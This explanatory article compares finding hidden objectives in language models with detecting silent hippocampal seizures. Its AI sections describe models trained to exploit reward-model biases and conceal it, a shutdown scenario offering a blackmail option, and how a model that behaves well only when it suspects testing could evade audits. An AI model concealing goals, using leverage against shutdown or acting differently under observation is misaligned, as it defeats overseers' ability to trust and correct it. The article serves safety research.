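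Researchers can also start with a known mechanism and search for its other uses. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three attention heads that track how many words remain when Llama 3.1 70B is asked for sentences of a set length. The heads compare position and target length with the same geometry as Haiku's boundary heads. Probes built from the heads' output responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells in unlabelled text. The team picked these examples by hand, so the results show that the mechanism has varied uses but not how often the model relies on it.

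### If the quantity mattered for safety

Breaking lines is harmless, but a model might store a more worrying quantity in the same way, such as its estimate of the probability that someone is testing it. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* proposes looking for this as a possible extension of work on simpler beliefs.

Suppose ten features covered that estimate, as ten cover the character count. A monitor that tracked only the near-certainty feature would miss a moderate estimate. Ablating that feature would leave the other nine in place, and might push the activation off the curve instead of lowering the estimate. A linear probe could still work well as an alarm, since one predicted the character count accurately despite the curve. The geometry would matter more for changing the estimate or finding out what the model compares it with.

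Such a curve would also be harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues could wrap a text at any width and know the correct count at every token. Nobody can set a model's suspicion to an exact level, so researchers would have to use prompts that resemble tests to varying degrees, and those prompts may differ in many other ways.

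## Hippocampal seizures that scalp electrodes do not register

A monitor that follows one feature can miss a quantity that a language model spreads over ten features. Neurologists have a similar problem with scalp EEG, the standard monitor for epilepsy, which picks up very little activity from the hippocampus. This structure deep in the temporal lobe is essential for forming memories and unusually prone to seizures.

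During a seizure, large groups of neurons fire together abnormally, typically for 10 seconds to 2 minutes. Between seizures, the same tissue often produces epileptic discharges, abnormal bursts that last less than a tenth of a second. Neurologists also call these bursts spikes, but each one involves many neurons, unlike the spikes of single neurons.

### How much cortex a scalp electrode needs

The voltage from a small patch of cortex falls with the square of the distance, so a patch 6 centimetres from an electrode contributes a ninth of what it would at 2 centimetres. Folding weakens the signal further, because the fields from a fold's two facing walls partly cancel. Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues (2024) add in *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* that some structures, such as the amygdala, may produce almost no field outside themselves. Such activity would lie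 in the null space of any sensor on the head, like the silent currents in MEG.

Whether a discharge is visible at the scalp also depends on how closely the active areas of cortex are synchronised. Suppose that each square centimetre of active cortex adds 4 microvolts at an electrode, and that a reader needs 30 microvolts to recognise a discharge against the background. If 10 square centimetres are active in unison, they produce 40 microvolts, which is enough. If their signals are independent, they typically produce only 4 × √10, or about 13 microvolts.

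In 2005, James Tao and colleagues measured how much cortex a discharge must cover to be visible on the scalp, by recording from the scalp and the surface of the temporal lobe at the same time. Discharges covering more than 10 square centimetres were visible on the scalp 90% of the time. Below 10 square centimetres, 10% were visible, and below 6, none were. Pigorini and colleagues note that the sheets holding the electrodes on the brain can weaken the scalp signal. In a later simulation that accounted for this, the threshold was 4 to 8 square centimetres.

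Seizures seem to need to involve at least as large an area to be visible on the scalp. *Intracranial EEG substrates of scalp EEG ictal patterns* reports that visible seizure patterns commonly involved 10 to 20 square centimetres, and that seizures confined to a few intracranial electrode contacts often produced no rhythm on the scalp. In *Epileptic arousals*, a study of seizures that occur as a person wakes, those visible on the scalp had spread to a median of nine brain regions, compared with three for the rest. Whether a seizure began on the outer surface of the brain did not predict its visibility.

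However, the required area depends on the signal. According to *Size of cortical generators of epileptic interictal events*, scalp electrodes can detect fast oscillations (80 to 200 cycles per second) from about 1 square centimetre of cortex. These oscillations are less than a tenth as large as ordinary discharges, but there is much less background noise at their frequencies.

Hippocampal seizures are often too small and too deep for scalp electrodes to register. In *Scalp EEG Correlates of Hippocampal Seizures*, Lee, Haider and colleagues (2023) recorded 1,709 of them in 27 candidates for epilepsy surgery. Only 43 (2.5%) produced a seizure pattern on the scalp. Since 75 seizures caused symptoms, at least 32 of those produced no scalp pattern. One patient had 793 seizures, almost half of the total, so the 2.5% may not be typical of patients. Pigorini and colleagues cite another set of 172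 seizures, all of which either caused no symptoms or left the patient aware. Scalp EEG detected a third of them.

### Two patients with Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have a higher risk of epilepsy, and the disease affects the hippocampus and nearby areas early. Doctors have usually regarded seizures as a late complication. Mice bred to model the disease have seizures with no obvious outward signs, which raised the question of whether patients have them too.

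In *Silent hippocampal seizures and spikes identified by foramen ovale electrodes*, Lam, Deck and colleagues (2017) looked for hippocampal seizures that scalp electrodes miss in two patients whose symptoms fluctuated. A surgeon passed a thin electrode through each cheek and then through the foramen ovale, a natural opening in the base of the skull. The electrodes lay in the fluid beside the hippocampus, without entering the brain. The team recorded from these electrodes and from the scalp at the same time.

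The first patient was a 67-year-old woman with a year of worsening memory and episodes of confusion that took days to clear. She had no history of seizures, and a 35-minute scalp recording during sleep was normal. Longer scalp monitoring found some abnormal waves, about 40 to 70 an hour on the left during sleep. The deep electrodes picked up as many as 850 discharges an hour during sleep, 95% of which did not appear on the scalp. In the first 12 hours they also recorded three seizures, all during sleep, and the scalp recording showed no seizure activity during any of them. She woke during one, and the other two had no outward signs.

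The second patient, aged 63, had dementia and sudden changes in anxiety. Her deep electrodes recorded up to 190 discharges an hour during sleep and no seizures, though she partly pulled out one electrode within a day. Again, more than 95% of the discharges did not appear in the scalp recording. The few that did looked like a sleep pattern that neurologists have traditionally considered harmless.

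The team gave the first patient levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug. She had no more seizures in the remaining 48 hours of recording, and her discharges fell by 65%. *New Approaches to Studying Silent Mesial Temporal Lobe Seizures in Alzheimer's Disease* (Lam, Cole and Cash, 2019) reports that her confusion largely resolved, except on two occasions when she forgot to take the drug. But three years after the recording, she had progressed to mild dementia. The second patient stopped taking levetiracetam because of its effects on her mood and behaviour.

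The return of confusion after missed doses suggests that the drug helped, but the recordings are weaker evidence. Seizures can cluster, so two days without one may be due to chance. Discharge rates also vary a lot without treatment. In a later study, one patient who took no epilepsy drugs had 142 discharges an hour on one night and 38 on another. The lower rate is 73% below the higher one, a larger difference than the apparent effect of the drug.

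### Larger studies and drug trials

The later study, *Epileptic activity on foramen ovale electrodes is associated with sleep and tau* (Devulder, Vanderlinden and colleagues, 2024), used the same electrodes in five more patients with Alzheimer's disease. All five had discharges near the hippocampus, most often in deep sleep. The typical share of discharges that also appeared on the scalp ranged from 0 to 5% across patients. In one patient, the scalp recording pointed to the wrong side of the brain.

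Another of the five, a 73-year-old woman, had episodes in which she turned pale and briefly lost consciousness. Her earlier overnight scalp recording had been normal. The deep electrodes recorded two seizures, lasting 79 and 58 seconds, that were not visible in the scalp signal. During the first, her heart stopped for five seconds. Devulder and colleagues suggest that seizures like these could cause some unexplained blackouts in people with Alzheimer's disease.

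The two studies cover seven patients, two of whom had five seizures between them. Devulder and colleagues chose their five patients from a group of 41 because those patients had a suspected history of seizures or abnormal scalp recordings, and Lam's team also had reasons to suspect seizures. The results therefore show that silent seizures occur in Alzheimer's disease, but not how often.

Larger studies have used recordings from outside the head. *Epilepsy and EEG abnormalities in neurodegenerative dementias* (2026) reports that 24-hour scalp EEG finds epileptic activity in 22 to 54% of patients with Alzheimer's disease but no obvious seizures, while routine recordings of 20 to 30 minutes find it in only 2 to 3%. Using more electrodes may also help. *Prevalence and localization of nocturnal epileptiform discharges in mild cognitive impairment* (2023) used 256 and found discharges in 6 of 13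 people with mild memory impairment and 2 of 20 healthy controls. But all these figures leave out anyone whose discharges never reach the scalp.

In one study, patients with detectable activity lost 3.9 points a year on a 30-point cognitive test, compared with 1.6 points for the others. The activity might speed up the decline, or a more aggressive form of the disease might cause both the activity and the faster decline.

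Treatment trials have had modest results so far. Devulder and colleagues cite a trial in which low-dose levetiracetam reduced overactivity in people with mild memory impairment and improved their cognitive function. In Alzheimer's disease, the same dose only slightly improved navigation and planning in patients with epileptic activity on scalp EEG. Some patients in the comparison group may have had silent discharges, which would have made the two groups look more alike. *Epilepsy and EEG abnormalities in neurodegenerative dementias* concludes that trials showing better outcomes are still awaited.

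If a trial treated every patient without first testing for silent seizures, a benefit would be hard to detect. Lam, Cole and Cash raise the possibility that only 10 to 15% of patients have these seizures. If 15% benefit and the rest do not, the average benefit across the trial is 15% of the benefit in those patients. Detecting it would take about 44 times (1/0.15²) as many participants as a trial that enrolled only those patients, assuming that outcomes vary equally in both trials.

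### The narrow view of deep electrodes

Deep electrodes can't simply replace scalp EEG. Placing them through the foramen ovale requires general anaesthesia, and complications become more common when the electrodes stay in for more than eight days. People with dementia may also become delirious in hospital or pull the electrodes out. Other implants reach more of the brain but require openings in the skull. In one comparison, complications affected 4.8% of patients with thin electrodes inserted into the brain and 15.5% of those with electrode sheets on its surface.

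Foramen ovale electrodes also record only from the tissue beside them. In Lam's second patient, the scalp electrodes picked up discharges from the frontal lobes that were absent from the deep recording. In a simulation described by Pigorini and colleagues, implanting electrodes on only one side of the brain would let doctors identify the side where a seizure began in 33% of cases. Adding scalp EEG raised this to 92%.

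Because of the risks, doctors implant electrodes only when they already suspect a problem and have some idea where it is. The scalp recording is often part of the reason for that suspicion, so the people with the least visible seizures may be the least likely to get the test that would reveal them. (Anyone searching a language model for an unknown problem also has to decide where to look closely before knowing what is there.)

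### Training a scalp detector on deep recordings

Many hippocampal discharges reach the scalp but are too faint for a reader to see. Pigorini and colleagues describe an unusually large hippocampal seizure, of 1,500 to 2,000 microvolts, that reached the scalp at about a hundredth of that size. A single discharge is usually too small to distinguish from the background, but researchers can make discharges visible by averaging many stretches of scalp EEG, each lined up with a discharge on the deep electrodes. If a discharge contributes 2 microvolts and the background varies by 20, averaging 1,600 examples reduces the background to 0.5. The method depends on the deep electrodes because they show which moments to average.

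Deep electrodes can also supply the labels for training a detector that needs only scalp EEG. Abou Jaoude, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Noninvasive Detection of Hippocampal Epileptiform Activity on Scalp Electroencephalogram*, trained one such detector, HEAnet, on simultaneous scalp and deep-electrode recordings from 51 people with temporal lobe epilepsy. An existing program marked about 970,000 discharges in the deep-electrode recordings made during sleep. HEAnet, a group of six neural networks, learned to predict from half a second of scalp EEG whether a discharge had occurred in the middle half of that window.

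The team tested HEAnet on patients who were not in its training data, using labels from two experts. They removed every discharge visible on the scalp, so a human reader could see none of those that remained. HEAnet's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for an earlier detector trained on about six hours of recordings from 18 patients. The table gives HEAnet's performance at two alarm thresholds.

| Share of alarms that are correct | Discharges detected | False alarms |
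|---|---|---|
| About 70% | 25% | 0.86 per minute |
| About 90% | 13% | 0.11 per minute |

The actual false-alarm rates are probably lower, because 43% of the supposed false alarms turned out to be discharges that the experts had missed in the deep-electrode recordings.

Missing most discharges matters less when a patient has hundreds an hour. At another hospital, HEAnet identified 15 of 22 people with epilepsy and wrongly flagged 1 of 24 without it. In another test, on one-hour recordings, it identified two patients whom both human experts had missed. These tests had no deep recordings to confirm individual detections, but they show that the detector can help with diagnosis.

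HEAnet may work less well in patients with Alzheimer's disease. At the stricter threshold, it gives about 7 false alarms an hour. If its accuracy were the same in these patients, it would detect about 110 of the 850 hourly discharges in Lam's first patient, and about 3 of the roughly 22 in the woman whose heart stopped during a seizure. False alarms would outnumber true detections in her case, although she was one of the patients with the most to gain from a diagnosis.

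A detector for the seizures themselves might help such patients. Lam, Cole and Cash describe one that looks for changes in how closely the signals at different scalp electrodes vary together. They trained it on 25 silent seizures from 10 patients and recordings from 13 controls, leaving out each patient in turn for testing. It found silent seizures in 4 of the 10 patients and detected an average of 30% of each patient's seizures, with 0.3 false alarms a day. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* gives medians of 81% sensitivity and 0.3 false alarms an hour for ordinary automatic seizure detectors. The silent-seizure detector misses far more seizures but raises far fewer false alarms, and it targets seizures that a human reader would not see at all.

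One of the 10 patients was Lam's first patient with Alzheimer's disease. The detector found all three of this patient's seizures and gave one false alarm, which is encouraging but is only a single case. Neither detector can find activity that leaves no trace on the scalp, however good its labels are. Lam, Cole and Cash expect that adapting such detectors to Alzheimer's disease will take more deep recordings from people who have it. Those recordings require surgery, which the detectors are meant to help later patients avoid.

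## A planted hidden objective and what each kind of access revealed

Researchers can test methods for finding hidden objectives in language models by training an objective into a model, giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know the objective, and scoring the auditor's answer. Scalp seizure detectors are harder to check. Neurologists can confirm a silent hippocampal seizure only with deep electrodes, so they rarely know what a scalp detector has missed.

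Marks and colleagues built the original auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known biases of a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model scores a chat model's replies during training, and a bias is something it scores too highly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later round played on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This variant put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits. To win, the auditor had to name the single motivation behind all of them.

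### Symptoms, training data and motive

Behavioural tests can reveal the model's habits, but these have almost nothing in common. An auditor who sees only the recipes might guess that the model strongly favours chocolate, and one who sees only the code might guess that it learned from bad programmers. Even with a complete list of the habits, an auditor would still have to think of the explanation unaided.

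Training data can supply that explanation. Some interpretability tools had helped auditors win earlier rounds, but Anthropic reports that they did so by helping trace the odd behaviour to the data that caused it.

An SAE is well suited to this kind of tracing. In a typical search, a researcher runs the model on a suspicious answer and records which features are active. Features for the answer's ordinary content will dominate, so the researcher compares each feature's activation a with its average b on normal answers to similar questions:

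excess = a − b

Suppose a dessert feature has an activation of 6.0 on a strange recipe and 5.5 on normal recipes, while a feature for what graders reward has activations of 2.0 and 0.1. The dessert feature is three times as active on the strange recipe, but its activation is only 0.5 higher there than on normal recipes, compared with 1.9 for the grader feature. The auditor then looks up the texts on which the grader feature is most active. If those texts include the documents that planted the objective, the auditor can read the objective in them.

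In such a search, the SAE links the answer to the documents, which explain the motive. A keyword search for "chocolate" in the same data might find the same documents without any access to activations. When an auditor with both the model's internals and its training data succeeds, it is therefore hard to tell which kind of access was responsible. The training data may also be no help outside the game because, as Anthropic points out, the data responsible for real misalignment might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

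### Translating an activation into words

Anthropic wanted to know whether an auditor could read the motive from the model's activations without first finding the data. It used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a whole activation vector in ordinary text. An NLA begins with three copies of a language model. One stays frozen and supplies activations. The second, the verbalizer, takes an activation v and writes an explanation of it. The third, the reconstructor, takes only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation:

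explanation = verbalizer(v)

v̂ = reconstructor(explanation)

Training rewards both networks when v̂ is similar to v, without any labels for what the activations mean. An NLA can combine words freely, whereas an SAE is limited to its dictionary of features. Unlike a probe for a known concept, an NLA doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Its unit of analysis is coarse, since it doesn't divide the vector into parts, but its vocabulary is very large.

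The training score measures how well the vector can be rebuilt from the explanation rather than whether the explanation is true, so the two networks could in principle settle on a private code. Anthropic found that the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, though they still contained made-up details. One explanation claimed the text included phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not.

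A small example shows why such mistakes might survive training. Suppose an activation has a strength of 3 along the direction for the passage's theme and 0.2 along the direction for one detail. An explanation with the right theme and an invented detail might produce a reconstruction with 3 along the theme, 0 along the true detail and 0.2 along the false one. Its cosine similarity with the original is 0.996. If the explanation gives the true detail but omits the theme, the similarity is only 0.07. Training therefore strongly rewards getting the theme right but gives very little reward for getting the detail right.

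Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations rather than relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them by other methods. This is sensible, but it helps least with motives, where an auditor most needs help, because nobody can check an invented motive against the transcript as they could an invented jacket. A real motive could also be a weak part of the vector, so an explanation could omit it and still describe most of the vector, much as an SAE can drop a weak concept.

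### Auditing without the training data

In the auditing game, Anthropic withheld the data used to implant the objective and trained both the NLAs and the comparison SAEs only on generic text.

| What the auditor had | How often it found the motivation |
|---|---|
| Other interpretability tools, no access to the implanting data | less than 3% |
| NLAs, no access to the implanting data | 12 to 15% |

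This separates out the contribution of internal access much better than the earlier rounds did. Behavioural tests and older tools were nearly useless without the data, while NLAs raised the success rate at least fourfold but still failed at least 85% of the time.

Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent. Ten attempts with a 12 to 15% chance of success each would include at least one success 72 to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% for ten attempts at 3%. But Anthropic could recognise a success because it knew the answer. An auditor of a real model would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need a way to identify the right one. The natural next step would be to use each proposed motive to predict new odd habits, then check whether the model has them.

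NLAs are also limited by compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation they explain. At 300 tokens each, explaining every position in a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens, so auditors have to sample. If a model represents its motive at only 5 of 10,000 positions, an auditor who reads 100 positions at random has about a 5% chance of finding one. A good guess about where to look, such as the tokens just before a strange choice, would raise that chance considerably.

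### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from a single target model are weak evidence for comparing tools. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* objects that earlier auditing games used only a few hand-built models, so a tool might have succeeded because of how a particular model was made.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares sets of auditing tools on 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two training methods for implanting them, and two for training the model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Black-box tools change only the prompt or how the model generates its reply. In prefilling, for example, the auditor writes the first words of the reply. White-box tools, such as SAEs and steering vectors, read or change activations. Scaffolded black-box tools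 use a second model to help question the target.

Anthropic's *AuditBench* summary compares 13 tool configurations. According to the summary, the best tools had the second model write many varied prompts for the target. White-box tools sometimes helped, but mainly on easier targets. Success also depended heavily on how the target had been trained.

This seems to conflict with the NLA result. One likely reason is that the agent in *AuditBench* is looking for a behaviour, which a sufficiently varied set of prompts can elicit. In the earlier game, the auditor could see plenty of odd behaviour and still not know the motive. The white-box tools also differed, since *AuditBench* came out some months before Anthropic published the NLA work. Testing NLAs on all 56 models would be useful.

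The benchmark also showed what Anthropic calls a tool-to-agent gap: tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent might not use a tool enough, separate its signal from the noise, or turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. In a hypothetical case, an agent consults a revealing feature in 60% of audits, notices its importance in half of those, and draws the right conclusion in half of the audits where it notices. It then succeeds in 15% of audits, although the evidence was available in all of them. A low success rate with an internal tool is therefore weak evidence that the model's activations lack the answer.

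### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

A more basic objection remains even with 56 models, because researchers planted all of these behaviours. An objective that arose on its own during ordinary training might leave fainter or more scattered traces.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives this objection some support. It compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model, using *AuditBench* as the test. The white-box version starts with the change in a weight matrix, which is always a sum of simple parts:

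W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are unit vectors, and the σ values give the size of each part, largest first. The method keeps only the first part, which isolates the implanted behaviour, so the behavioural change was evidently very concentrated. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, this reduces about 67 million numbers to two vectors of 8,192 numbers and a scale.

Some of that concentration may come from how the models were made. *AuditBench* used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that allows only a small number of such parts. Months of reinforcement learning on many tasks would change a model in many ways, and any objective that emerged would be mixed in with the other changes. Developers usually keep earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), so they could still compare the model with those, but no checkpoint would differ from it only in lacking the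 objective.

The other method in the same study needs no access to weights or activations, only the probabilities that each model gives to possible next tokens. It amplifies the differences between them. In a simple version, with reference probability p_ref and fine-tuned probability p_tuned, each token gets the weight

p_tuned × (p_tuned / p_ref)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a revealing word from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, and an ordinary word from 0.30 to 0.33. In normal use, the revealing word is 330 times less likely than the ordinary one, and an auditor would probably never see it. The new weights are 0.1 and 0.363, so the ordinary word is now less than four times as likely as the revealing one. The study calls this a black-box method, but token probabilities give much more detail than the sampled text that most users see. More detailed outputs may provide much of the benefit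 people expect from internal access, at least when a clean reference model exists.

Planted objectives could be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained these models not to confess. A model that acquired an objective by accident might not have had such training, and might reveal the objective when asked directly. On balance, the objection still seems right. The planted cases are good for ranking tools, but their success rates shouldn't be read as the chance of finding a real hidden objective.

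### Suspicion that a model does not write down

Recent models increasingly recognise tests, and they don't always write this down in their reasoning. They may therefore behave differently in tests than in use, which limits how much auditors can rely on behaviour.

Anthropic used NLAs to look for cases where Claude suspected a test without saying so. In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs, Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA explanations of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

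In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed any. The explanations also showed these signs on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

The low figure for real conversations shows that NLAs don't report suspicion everywhere, but it doesn't fully rule out a mistake by the verbalizer. Because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, it might infer from an activation representing a contrived dilemma that the scene is a test, and include that in its output, even though the original model hadn't inferred it. Real conversations contain few contrived dilemmas, so they would produce few of these errors. The SWE-bench result is harder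 to explain this way, because its problems come from real software projects.

These percentages also don't measure how the suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic tried to connect the two in its later audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

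A causal test could measure that effect:

effect = P(misbehaves | suspicion suppressed) − P(misbehaves | normal run)

Researchers can suppress the suspicion by steering, which means changing activations along a direction associated with it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for deception, mentions that alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview used such steering. The studies of refusal show that changing one direction often changes more than researchers intend. A rise in misbehaviour could therefore come from general damage to the model, so the test needs a control in which researchers steer with equal strength along unrelated directions.

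The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the less an auditor can learn from its good behaviour. A model with a hidden objective might behave well whenever it suspects a test and misbehave half the time otherwise. If it suspects 20% of tests, it misbehaves in 40% of all tests and has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting through 20 independent tests without misbehaving. If it suspects 95%, it misbehaves in only 2.5% and has about a 60% chance of getting through all 20, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that it has no hidden objective.

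Reading the model's written reasoning helps only while the suspicion appears there. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

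### What outside assessors can examine

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter models' awareness of being tested. Without it, Apollo says, evaluators may soon be unable to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access in late 2026, but most of the published terms cover access to models, documents and staff more than to activations.

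Before that, an outside review could depend almost entirely on the developer's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the nonprofit evaluator METR, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Syzov's *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. How far they can study activations therefore depends on which tools those teams use. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can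 require redactions in narrow categories, including information about model architectures.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an arrangement that divides the work among four organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

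| Assessor | Main question | Material it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | How can OpenAI monitor, debug and align training runs? | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| METR | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that existing monitors missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
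| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts |

Only Goodfire's role centres on internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. What Apollo and METR can learn depends largely on what access to a checkpoint means in practice. An assessor who can run the checkpoint with their own code can record every activation, while one who can only send it prompts can do black-box tests on a model the public hasn't seen.

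Transluce will see raw chains of thought, which are more revealing than the edited versions users get. But the raw chains are still text the model writes, so they won't reveal a suspicion that appears only in its activations. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

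Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access it received as "scoped" and given to six people over four months. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

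Giving an assessor more access doesn't guarantee that the public sees more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not what happens inside its models, but it shows how redaction can limit what an assessor publishes. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. An assessor who traced a hidden objective to particular components of a model might likewise be allowed to report the objective but not describe the components.
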